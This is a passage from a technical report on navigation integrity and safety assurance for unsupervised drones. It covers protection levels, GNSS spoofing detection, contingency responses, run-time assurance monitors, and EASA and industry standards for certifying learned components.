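Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, explain that these shared errors can sometimes affect more than half of the features in a picture. Lighting, for example, can shift the apparent position of a corner in the same direction every time. If 60 per cent of the features agree on the wrong answer, a method that discards the minority throws away the good ones and makes the result worse.

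Over look-alike terrain, the computed position can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate. In the particle filter that Gao and colleagues tested over uniform forest, the position guesses kept clustering around similar-looking but incorrect places. Software that measures uncertainty by the spread of the guesses would report a small error there. A matcher can also return the best of several bad alignments. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) argues that a high-integrity system has to detect when every alignment is bad. The system should also detect when a landmark fixes the aircraft's position in only one direction, as a painted line does across its width but not along its length.

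It is therefore useful for a navigation system to be able to withhold a doubtful fix. *SASGeo* (2026) proposes a map matcher that can do this, but the evidence for it so far comes from synthetic data. Many visual navigation systems always supply their best guess. Zhu and colleagues cite ORB-SLAM3 as an example, a widely used open-source program that can relocate itself after losing track but does not calculate the risk that the new location is wrong.

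### How often the bounds have held

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels, or bounds on position error, for a camera in a simulated landing. At 2 kilometres from the runway, using only its four corners, the bound along the approach path exceeded 700 metres, while the sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 metres. Taking the aircraft's orientation from another sensor cut the bound along the path to below 140 metres. Using more landmarks also reduced it. At 1 kilometre, going from 4 points to 30 cut it from over 400 metres to below 26. They left tests on real runway images to later work, so the study gives the size of the bounds but not how often the actual error stays within them.

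Yin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization*, matched drone pictures to maps that include surface heights. They drew a region around each estimated position, meant to contain the reference position 90 per cent of the time, and checked whether it did.

| Test | How often the 90% region held |
|---|---|
| New pictures at 24 places used in calibration | 92.8% |
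| New pictures at 3 places used in calibration | 98.2% |
| 24 places, each left out of calibration in turn | 90.8% |
| Earlier version of the method, 3 places | 82.6% |
| The smallest of those 3 places, 16 pictures | 56% |

The third row is the most encouraging, because the software had not seen the place where it was tested. But the pictures and maps in all these tests came from the same image reconstruction, which makes matching easier than with an old map from another source. The last two rows show that an overall figure can hide poor results at one place. The earlier version's estimate of its typical error was about 4 metres at all three places, while the actual median errors were 0.2, 0.4 and 9.9 metres.

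Even a perfect result would fall well short of a protection level, because a 90 per cent region may fail once in ten pictures and a protection level might have to hold in all but one in 100,000. Yin and colleagues' largest test produced 629 positions, far too few to measure a failure rate that low.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a guarantee that does not depend on a bell curve. The developer collects errors from past flights, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses one near the top of the list as the bound. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), which applies the method to mapping and positioning, gives the rule:

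place in the list = (1 − permitted risk) × (number of past errors + 1), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a permitted risk of 10 per cent, the bound is the 90th smallest error. For a risk of one in 100,000, the developer needs at least 99,999 past errors. With fewer, the rule gives an infinite bound.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that the guarantee also requires the data to be "exchangeable". The new flight has to resemble the old ones closely enough that its errors could have come from anywhere in the list. For example, errors collected in summer do not bound errors over snow. Thousands of pictures from one flight also provide much less evidence than as many independent pictures would, because neighbouring pictures share the same light and ground. The guarantee is an average over all flights, so it can hold overall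 while failing regularly in one valley.

Researchers are developing protection levels for other sensors too. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) calculates them for a lidar system by adding a bound on the map's error to a bound on the motion estimate's error. *IM-GIV* (2024) covers combined satellite, inertial and camera data, so it is less useful to a drone without a trustworthy satellite signal.

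### Recognising a false satellite signal

RAIM can detect spoofing when the false distances conflict with the genuine ones. If all the distances fit the same false position, they pass the test and the protection level stays small. To detect this kind of spoofing, the drone has to compare its satellite-derived position with a source that does not depend on radio signals.

The inertial measurement unit (IMU) is the obvious sensor to check a satellite position against. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes methods that combine satellite and inertial data in a Kalman filter and check whether the two disagree. Researchers have tested one of these methods on three smartphones under several kinds of spoofing, processing the data on a separate computer. Inertial data can reveal a sudden jump in the satellite position, but a cheap IMU drifts too quickly to reveal a gradual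 shift.

VIO can expose some slow pulls. Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres per second and a false signal drags its satellite position sideways at 1 metre per second. The satellite position is normally uncertain by 3 metres along each axis, and VIO's uncertainty grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown. The disagreement crosses the 1 per cent threshold after about 13 seconds, when the satellite position is wrong by 13 metres. This error exceeds the 10-metre alert limit, but a drone on the centre line still has room to stop inside the corridor.

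If VIO drifts by 12 per cent instead, the same test never detects the false signal. After a minute the satellite position is 60 metres off, but VIO's uncertainty is 86 metres, so the score is only 0.5. Both figures grow at a steady rate, so waiting longer does not help. Map fixes solve this problem where the map is good. With a fix accurate to 5 metres, the test rejects any satellite position more than 18 metres away, however slowly the error built up.

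The comparison works only if the sources are independent. Navigation software often uses satellite data to estimate the IMU's biases, so a false signal can corrupt the inertial track used to detect it. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) addresses a similar overlap. It compares two position estimates that use the same satellite measurements, so it treats the comparison as a health check rather than an independent bound.

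Another defence is to add cryptographic authentication to satellite messages, which lets a receiver check that the data are genuine. Stealthy spoofing is still difficult to detect, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers this defence.

Some of these methods have been tested in flight. *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train Garcia, De Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system that monitors the integrity of its satellite position and takes corrections from cameras and terrain data. The team flew it under deliberate jamming and spoofing at Jammertest 2025, a test event in Norway. Their published summary gives no detection times or false alarm rates, which a safety case would need.

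### When to trust satellites again

A drone that has rejected its satellite position also needs a rule for accepting it again. Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, built a monitor for a simulated car that combines satellite and camera positions. The monitor blocks the satellite position if the protection level reaches a limit based on the width of the road. Below that limit, it gives the satellite position less weight when the protection level rises well above its average over the last 20 steps. At one and a half times the average, the weight is one half.

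The relative rule reacts quickly to a sudden loss of quality. But if the protection level rises and stays high, the recent average rises too, and the weight recovers even though the position is no better. The fixed limit prevents the worst consequences of this. Neither rule detects a convincing false signal with a small protection level, so the drone still has to compare the position with other sources.

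That comparison is weak after a long stretch without satellite positioning. After a drone has flown 5 kilometres on VIO with 2 per cent drift, its position estimate is uncertain by 100 metres, so the 1 per cent test accepts a satellite position up to 300 metres away. The software would then give that satellite position 99.9 per cent of the weight. Accepting a single false position could therefore undo the benefit of having rejected the false signal earlier.

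A safer procedure would be slow to accept and quick to reject:

1. Receive satellite positions and compare them with the drone's own estimate, but do not steer by them.
2. Obtain a map fix first, which narrows the accepted disagreement from 300 metres to 18.
3. Compare the movement reported by the satellites with the movement measured by VIO over several hundred metres.
4. Compare the satellite position with further map fixes, and start again if any check fails.

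The checks in steps 2 and 3 catch different errors. A false position with a constant offset of 100 metres moves as the drone does, so it passes the movement check but fails against the map. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one may pass the first map check and then fail the movement check. While map fixes are available, the drone loses little by waiting to trust the satellite position. Without them, waiting does not make that position trustworthy, because a constant offset will agree with the movement VIO estimates for as long as the false signal lasts.

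## Deciding what to do when nobody can step in

A drone's software has to choose a response when it detects that the radio link has failed or that its position estimate may be wrong. If an operator is on the link, the response only has to keep the drone safe until they take over, but on an unsupervised flight it has to remain safe until the drone is on the ground.

### What each response needs to know

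| Response | What the drone must know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Its position on the map | It leaves the corridor without detecting the error |
| Hold | Its speed over the ground | It drifts, or the battery runs down |
| Climb to regain the link | Its height | It enters airspace that crewed aircraft use |
| Return home | Its position and the home position | It lands somewhere else |
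| Divert to a nearer site | Its position and the site's position | It misses the site |
| Land at once | Its height and its speed over the ground | It lands on whatever is below |
| End the flight by cutting power | Nothing, once the command comes | It falls on whatever is below |

A lost link on its own doesn't make the mission unsafe. If the approval covers unsupervised flight and the position estimate is good, the drone can continue. A drone behind a hill may regain the link by climbing, because its radio signals travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat ground, climbing from 40 to 120 metres extends the radio horizon from about 26 kilometres to about 45. Climbing doesn't help if the radio is broken, and it takes the drone closer to crewed aircraft. Air traffic controllers also need to know in advance what the drone will do when it loses the link, which they didn't in the 2006 Predator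 accident.

Returning home is a sensible default after a lost link because the satellite position is usually still good. It fails when the drone no longer has a reliable position. The software calculates the route home by subtracting the drone's position from the home position, so any position error carries over into the route. Suppose a drone is 3 kilometres east of home and a false signal has shifted its estimated position 500 metres north. The drone flies 3 kilometres west and 500 metres south, then lands 500 metres south of home, and its software records a normal arrival.

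A drone without a satellite position can still attempt the return if its visual-inertial odometry (VIO) is working. After 3 kilometres, it would be about 60 metres off at 2 per cent drift, or 360 metres at 12 per cent.

### A set of responses that NASA flew

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes how NASA researchers tested fixed responses to hazards on an eight-motor drone. A second computer monitored the flight for hazards and sent commands to an ordinary autopilot. If navigation failed or the battery ran low, it commanded the drone to land at once. If the link was lost, the drone flew to an assigned landing point, and if it came within 15 metres of an obstacle, it hovered. When several hazards occurred together, landing at once took priority, followed by flying to the assigned landing point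 and then hovering.

Another function checked whether the autopilot could carry out each command. It always allowed an immediate landing but allowed hovering only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation and velocity. Flying to the assigned point also required valid coordinates. Resuming the route required the pilot's permission as well, so an unsupervised drone following the same rule could never continue its mission after a false alarm.

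The team made 61 flights in which the computer only logged its commands, then 54 in which the drone carried them out. The buildings and crowds were virtual. Ancel and colleagues describe two flights in detail. The computer issued its commands in the intended order on both, but neither flight included a loss of navigation. The monitor for that hazard checks the number of satellites and the estimated horizontal uncertainty, and a convincing false signal could pass both checks.

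The pilot also took over soon after each response, so the tests don't show how the responses would have ended. With no pilot, a drone hovering beside a building would stay there until its battery ran low and then land. On one flight, the drone received the command to land immediately near a dense virtual crowd, because a crash there would have done the most harm. The pilot took back control within seconds, but an unsupervised drone would have come down on or near the people the rule is meant to protect.

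An unsupervised drone needs rules that lead to a safe landing without help. A simple set could look like this:

| What the software detects | Speed over the ground reliable? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link, good position | Yes | Continue, or divert if the approval requires it |
| Protection level too high | Yes | Hold for up to 30 seconds to get a map fix, then divert to a site within reach |
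| Protection level too high | No | Land at once |
| Boundary ahead | Yes | Brake and turn back |
| Boundary ahead, and braking has failed | Either | End the flight |
| Aircraft on a collision course | Either | Avoid it, then apply the row that fits |

Military operators may prefer a drone to finish its mission even where these rules would end the flight.

### Choosing a place to land

The operator can choose landing sites before take-off, but a drone without satellite navigation can reliably reach only the nearby ones. Suppose each site is a field 100 metres across and the drone aims for the middle, so it can be up to 50 metres off and still land in the field. If its position is uncertain by 5 metres at the start, VIO can add up to 45 metres of error. At 2 per cent drift, the drone can reach a field 2.25 kilometres away, so the route needs a field at least every 4.5 kilometres. At 12 per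 cent, it needs one every 750 metres. If these drift rates are averages rather than worst cases, the fields have to be closer still.

A map can't show whether people are having a picnic in the field where the drone plans to land, so the drone has to check with a camera or lidar when it arrives. It also needs enough battery left to try a second site.

NASA's software uses a drone's position, speed and heading, along with the wind, to estimate where the drone would fall if it lost control. It then estimates the probability of casualties from the number of people there, how sheltered they are, the impact area and the energy of the crash. The software recommends a response based on that probability and the likelihood of losing control.

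Whether a drone should land at once or divert to an empty field depends on how likely it is to fall on the way. Suppose a slow, controlled landing is a tenth as likely to hurt somebody as a fall, and the ground on the way to the field is as crowded as the ground below the drone. Landing at once is then safer only if the chance of falling on the way is above one in ten. A nearly empty battery may justify landing at once. Losing the satellite position does not if VIO still works, but landing at once makes sense if the drone has no other source of position.

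### Avoiding other aircraft without a link

A drone can detect other aircraft from the positions they broadcast or with its own cameras and radar. The software compares a broadcast position with the drone's own, so if the drone's position is wrong by 150 metres, the calculated separation can be wrong by the same amount. Where there is jamming, the broadcast may also be missing or false. A camera or radar measures the other aircraft's direction, and sometimes its distance, relative to the drone, so it doesn't need the drone's position on a map.

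These sensors need a long range. If a light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second approaches a drone flying at 20 metres per second head-on, the gap closes by 80 metres every second. A drone that descends at 3 metres per second takes about 17 seconds to drop 50 metres. If confirming the detection takes another 3 seconds, the drone has to detect the aircraft about 1.6 kilometres away. A drone that started at 80 metres would then be only 30 metres above the ground, where trees and power lines are a hazard.

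The systems for avoiding aircraft and the ground therefore have to work together. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has developed automatic systems for both on fighters and combined them. For small drones, Ancel and colleagues were only starting to test how their hazard responses would work alongside a system for avoiding aircraft.

*ASCOS certification case study*, a European study by Delaigue, Heckmann and colleagues (2015), considers an onboard system that takes over a pilot's decisions when something fails. It calls an aircraft "uncontrolled" when neither the remote pilot nor this system can manage it. On an unsupervised flight no pilot is available, so the aircraft becomes uncontrolled if the onboard system fails. Delaigue and colleagues also found that air traffic management has to coordinate its response with the aircraft,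 so controllers need to know what the aircraft will do.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

The software that flies a route may be too complex to verify, especially if it includes learned components. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over when that software is about to fly the aircraft past a safety limit. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes that predicting whether an aircraft will be safe over the next short stretch is far simpler than navigating a whole route.

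For a drone approaching a geofence, it works like this:

1. The untrusted controller outputs a command, such as "fly east at 20 metres per second".
2. An input check confirms that the position, speed and height data are valid before passing them on.
3. The monitor calculates whether the drone could still stop before the fence if it obeyed the command a moment longer.
4. If it could not, the switch disconnects the controller and connects the fallback.
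5. The fallback brakes, then holds or lands.

Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The Boeing 777 has a version of it, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

The monitor and fallback still need their own evidence. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives NASA's preliminary recommendations, which the table summarizes.

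| Part | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Input check | The data are valid and reach the right functions |
| Monitor | It detects a violation in time, in all foreseeable conditions, and whatever disables the controller does not disable it |
| Switch | Changing over doesn't make the aircraft unstable |
| Fallback | It is safe from any state in which the monitor could trigger it, and the same fault does not disable it |

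The fallback must work from any state in which the switch might activate it, which is hard to achieve. For example, a braking routine that the developer has tested only in level flight may fail if the switch activates it during a steep turn.

Engineers disagree about how to show that the fallback is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach, in which engineers thoroughly verify the fallback, monitor and switching logic before flight. In another, the software repeatedly calculates a safe path during the flight and can always revert to the latest one. Without satellite navigation, the safety of that path depends on how accurately the drone estimates its position.

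### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The main industry standard for run-time assurance is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving the complex software safe at the design stage. With run-time assurance, a developer can also update that software after approval with fewer changes to the approval itself.

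Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard in *ASTM F3269*, a paper written while the standard was in draft. The monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed, so if a failure of the route planner could be catastrophic, they all need the highest level. The developer also has to check "coverage", which means that every condition in which the complex software may operate has a monitor that can detect the software's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or prohibit flight in that condition. Under this rule, a drone whose fallback needs a camera to land could not fly at night, even if its route planner works in the dark.

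Brat and Pai's recommendations for NASA differ from the ASTM standard on the untrusted controller. The standard allows a controller that has not gone through the usual assurance process, although it warns against using a monitor to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai keep the obligations on the controller, because a well-developed controller is a further defence if the parts interact in an unexpected way. Their position is safer for unsupervised flight, since safety depends on the monitor and fallback alone every time the controller misbehaves.

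The standard also lets a human act as the fallback. In one of its examples, a pilot can disengage a learning autopilot if the automatic fallback isn't enough. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the safety pilot as the usual catch-all in flight tests of autonomous aircraft. A developer who copies such a design for an unsupervised drone also has to replace the pilot with another fallback.

### How far from the fence to act

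The monitor has to act early enough to allow for position error, reaction time and braking:

margin = protection level + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A drone with a protection level of 150 metres, a speed of 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 4 metres per second squared needs a margin of 150 + 20 + 50 = 220 metres. Wind and path-following error would add to this. Halving the speed reduces the margin by only about 48 metres, because most of it is the allowance for position error.

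In a square area 1 kilometre on each side, the drone loses this margin along every edge:

| Protection level | Margin | Share of the area it can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 71% |
| 50 m | 120 m | 58% |
| 150 m | 220 m | 31% |
| 300 m | 370 m | 7% |
| 430 m | 500 m | None |

The usable area can also shrink during the flight. Suppose a drone flies parallel to the fence, 200 metres inside it, with a protection level that starts at 30 metres and grows by 10 metres for every 100 metres flown without a map fix. After 1 kilometre, or 50 seconds, the protection level is 130 metres and the required margin has reached 200 metres, so the monitor makes the drone brake even though it has flown straight.

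Braking works only if the autopilot carries out the command. In 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite the incident in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, which describes Safeguard, NASA's independent geofence. Ordinary geofences run on the same computer and use the same sensors as the autopilot, so one failure can disable both. Safeguard is a separate unit with its own position sensors, and it can cut power to the motors.

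Safeguard uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the fence itself, which the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside the fence, separated from it by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary lies further inside, so that the autopilot has a chance to turn the drone back before it reaches the terminate boundary. Safeguard recalculates the two inner boundaries as the drone moves.

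A drone that loses power at 20 metres per second and a height of 80 metres falls for about 4 seconds and travels about 81 metres horizontally, ignoring drag. With a protection level of 150 metres, the terminate boundary is therefore 231 metres from the fence. The 220-metre braking margin is too short, because the drone would lose power before it started to brake. The drone has to start braking about 253 metres from the fence, which leaves only 24 per cent of the square. Wind and slowing propellers change the path of a real fall, so NASA (2020) deliberately ended flights on two aircraft to measure that path.

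False alarms limit how readily a monitor can cut power. The safety target in the earlier example allowed one uncontrolled descent in 2,000 hours. A monitor that checks once a second makes 7.2 million checks in that time, and a single false alarm that cut power would use up the allowance. The consistency test with 36 false alarms an hour could be used to trigger a hold but never a power cut. Even a hold can cause trouble if the monitor keeps switching between it and the complex controller, so a developer would normally require the drone to move well inside the limit before the monitor hands control back.

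### The ground collision record

The best operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, pulls the aircraft up at the last moment. The monitor here oversees a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

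DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people. Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service, one test programme made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably come from different dates.

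This is strong evidence that an automatic recovery can save aircraft in service. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents is harder to assess, because a count of saves doesn't include the times the system failed to act or acted without need. The task is also easier than keeping a GPS-denied drone inside a fence, because the terrain rarely changes and pulling up is almost always the right response. AFRL also states that the system relies on GPS, so the record provides little evidence about flight with a false position.

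### Learned agents and safety pilots

The Air Force has also let learned components fly a fighter. The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, and researchers use it to test AI agents for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 AI flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in these tests but some differences from simulation.

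In 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) adds that officials would not give the win–loss record.

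The absence of interventions is encouraging, but the programme made only 21 test flights. Even if all of them had been dogfights, a system that needed pilot intervention on 13 per cent of flights would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 21 without one. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the later ones tested different software from the earlier ones.

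In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). A parallel programme tested rules that stop an agent from exceeding user-set limits, as Kohler (2026) describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. By July 2026 AI agents were also flying standard F-16s with an added control kit. DARPA (2026) reports that a pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch.

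These flights show that learned software can fly a fast jet through demanding manoeuvres. They provide little evidence for unsupervised flight, because a trained pilot on board could see outside and take over if everything else failed.

### A monitor with the same wrong position

The main objection to run-time assurance is that if the monitor and the controller use the same position estimate, both fail when it is wrong. This is why the spoofed drone in the earlier example left its corridor without triggering the geofence, and formally verifying the monitor would not have helped.

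Safeguard's separate receiver protects against a faulty autopilot, but a spoofer can deceive both that receiver and the autopilot's at once. Dill and colleagues acknowledge that satellite positioning is a single point of failure, and they allow for a second position source on missions that need more assurance. Tech Briefs reports that Safeguard can work without relying solely on GPS.

The example drone strays once in 1,000 hours, and its target is one undetected stray in 100,000 hours, so the monitor has to detect 99 strays out of 100. If 5 per cent of position faults also corrupt the monitor's position, the rate of undetected strays can't fall below one in 20,000 hours, however good the monitor's software is. To meet the target, the monitor must be independent enough that fewer than 1 per cent of position faults also affect it.

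One option is to give the monitor a position from different sensors and a different map. The developer then has to look for anything else the two position sources share, such as a power supply or a clock. Another option is to have the monitor use the protection level, as in the margin calculation, so that it acts when the position becomes uncertain. This helps only if the protection level grows with the error, and it may not when a false signal changes smoothly.

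Some limits don't need a position estimate. A timer that ends the flight after 10 minutes keeps a drone with a top airspeed of 20 metres per second within 12 kilometres of take-off in still air, or within 18 kilometres in a 10-metre-per-second wind. A timer can't keep a drone inside a 100-metre corridor, but it can limit how many towns a runaway drone could reach. A false satellite position can't affect the timer as long as it runs on its own clock.

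## Assuring the parts that were trained on data

The flag detector, the image matcher and the network that finds runway corners in earlier examples are all learned components. Engineers assure the rest of an aircraft's software by tracing each line of code back to a written requirement. This doesn't work for learned components because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows.

### How conventional avionics software gets approved

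American and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) for software on aircraft. It requires more work for software whose failure could do more harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, showing that each one can change the decision it belongs to |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
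| C | Major | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | The main requirements only |

At levels A to C, the developer builds a chain of links from each requirement to the tests. For the example drone, one chain could look like this:

1. Requirement: the software shall command a hold if the protection level stays above 10 metres for 2 seconds.
2. Design: compare the protection level with the limit ten times a second and count the failures in a row.
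3. Code: a counter, and a line that commands a hold when the counter reaches 20.
4. Tests: 9 metres for a minute gives no hold, 11 metres for 1 second gives no hold, and 11 metres for 3 seconds gives a hold.

An assessor can trace each requirement to its code and tests, and trace the code back to its requirement. A requirement with no code or test describes a function that nobody built or checked, and code with no requirement may do something that nobody wanted. The developer also records which lines run during the tests. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose.

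Few small drones carry software developed this way, but their assessors still need to know why the software does what it does, which the chain establishes.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. A typical node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive. One node might calculate 0.8 times its first input, minus 0.3 times its second, plus 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the error on a large set of examples.

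The requirement "find the position to within 10 metres" applies to all the weights together, so no engineer can say which requirement a weight of 0.8 comes from, or what would go wrong if it were 0.7. Test coverage stops being useful too, because a badly trained network can pass that check as easily as a good one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the nodes to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage.

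DO-178C still works for the code that does the network's arithmetic. It does not adequately cover the weights, which determine the network's behaviour but have no requirements of their own.

### EASA's levels and learning assurance

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have over the person using them. The table takes its levels from a paper that EASA (2026) wrote for Asia-Pacific regulators, and its split of Level 3 from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the agency's latest guidance.

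| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Improves what a person perceives, or helps them choose | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and acts on them | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3A | Has full authority | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted |
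| 3B | Has full authority | Nothing |

Level 3B closely resembles the legal definition of an autonomous operation, in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. An image matcher only estimates a position, but on an unsupervised flight the aircraft steers by that estimate without human intervention. The system containing the matcher would therefore most likely count as Level 3B.

EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of the missing chain, meaning planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer has to show that the network meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, works on data it was not trained on, and remains stable under small disturbances. The operational design domain partly replaces traceability, because a developer who cannot say which rule produced an output can at least show that the input was within the conditions the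 network was built and tested for.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks at level C or below that were trained before the flight on examples with known answers. A developer also can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The proposed rules have a similar limit. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of draft specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). They do not cover an unsupervised drone, which is at Level 3. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

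### Level 3 and reinforcement learning in proposed Issue 03

EASA published its first guidance for Level 3 on 3 June 2026, in proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, and took comments until 12 August. A concept paper shows applicants what the agency expects to require, but it is not law. The proposed issue describes Level 3 as opening the way to operations where the human user is remote or not present (EASA, 2026).

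*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, which covers the opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

Delegated oversight is the kind that matters for unsupervised flight. It is close to the run-time monitor described earlier, so it too can fail if it relies on the same false position as the system it monitors. It also has an obvious legal problem, because it uses software that imitates a person to meet a requirement for human oversight. Pilots have objected to the general direction. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers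 and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority.

Another proposal in Issue 03 would give credit for a "net safety benefit". An AI system shown to make an operation safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, unless its failure would be catastrophic. A drone that replaces low-flying crewed helicopters on power-line inspections might qualify. If its network needed level B, the credit could lower that to level C, where EASA already accepts networks. But the credit would not make the network less likely to send the drone into a town, so an assessor should keep the ground risk calculation separate from it.

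Issue 03 also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, from a score for its performance. Nobody supplies the right answer for each situation, so an assessor has no labelled data set to inspect. The blog post says that assurance depends on whether the "training data, scenarios or knowledge base" are correct, complete and representative. For reinforcement learning, the scenarios presumably take the place of the data. A developer who used simulation to train a drone to avoid obstacles would then have to show that the simulated winds, obstacles and sensor faults cover those in real flight.

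The draft's numbering also suggests that reinforcement learning needs some other way to verify the trained model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists how the old objectives map to the new ones. The objective to verify a trained model against its requirements is now labelled SU-LM-11, while one about whether verification is complete is labelled SUR-DA-14. S, U and R probably stand for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning shares the second objective but not the first.

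### ED-324, the joint standard

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing a standard for learned components since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard adds a layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. This layer covers the data, the training and the checks that the trained network still works once it is on the aircraft.

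SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue applies to drones as well as crewed aircraft, but it leaves out much of what an unsupervised drone might need:

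- networks at levels A and B, on which the committee has not agreed any guidance
- reinforcement learning, for which a study of the gaps is due in June 2027
- networks that keep learning in flight
- information security and human factors, which have separate reports still in draft.

The security gap matters a great deal for an aircraft that has to fly among falsified signals, and the restriction to level C matters at least as much. If a navigation failure could kill people on the ground and nothing else would catch it, the network would probably be level A or B under the usual safety analysis, and the standard cannot be used at those levels.

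Until a standard is published, applicants and regulators agree on conditions for each project. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects anyway. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process and would rather see the finished network evaluated.

### One image matcher, from domain to service

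Suppose a developer wants to put a learned image matcher on the drone in the corridor. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named, but the steps follow EASA's guidance.

Learning assurance starts from a concept of operations, an operational domain and a narrower design domain for the AI part, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The drone's domain, set out earlier, requires a landing at least 30 minutes before sunset. The matcher has no information about sunset, so its domain has to describe the pictures: a minimum brightness, a tilt of up to 15 degrees, blur of no more than 2 pixels, and a map less than two years old. The developer then has to show that a flight within the drone's domain always produces pictures within the matcher's domain. On a cloudy December afternoon,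 the pictures could be too dark well before the sunset limit applies.

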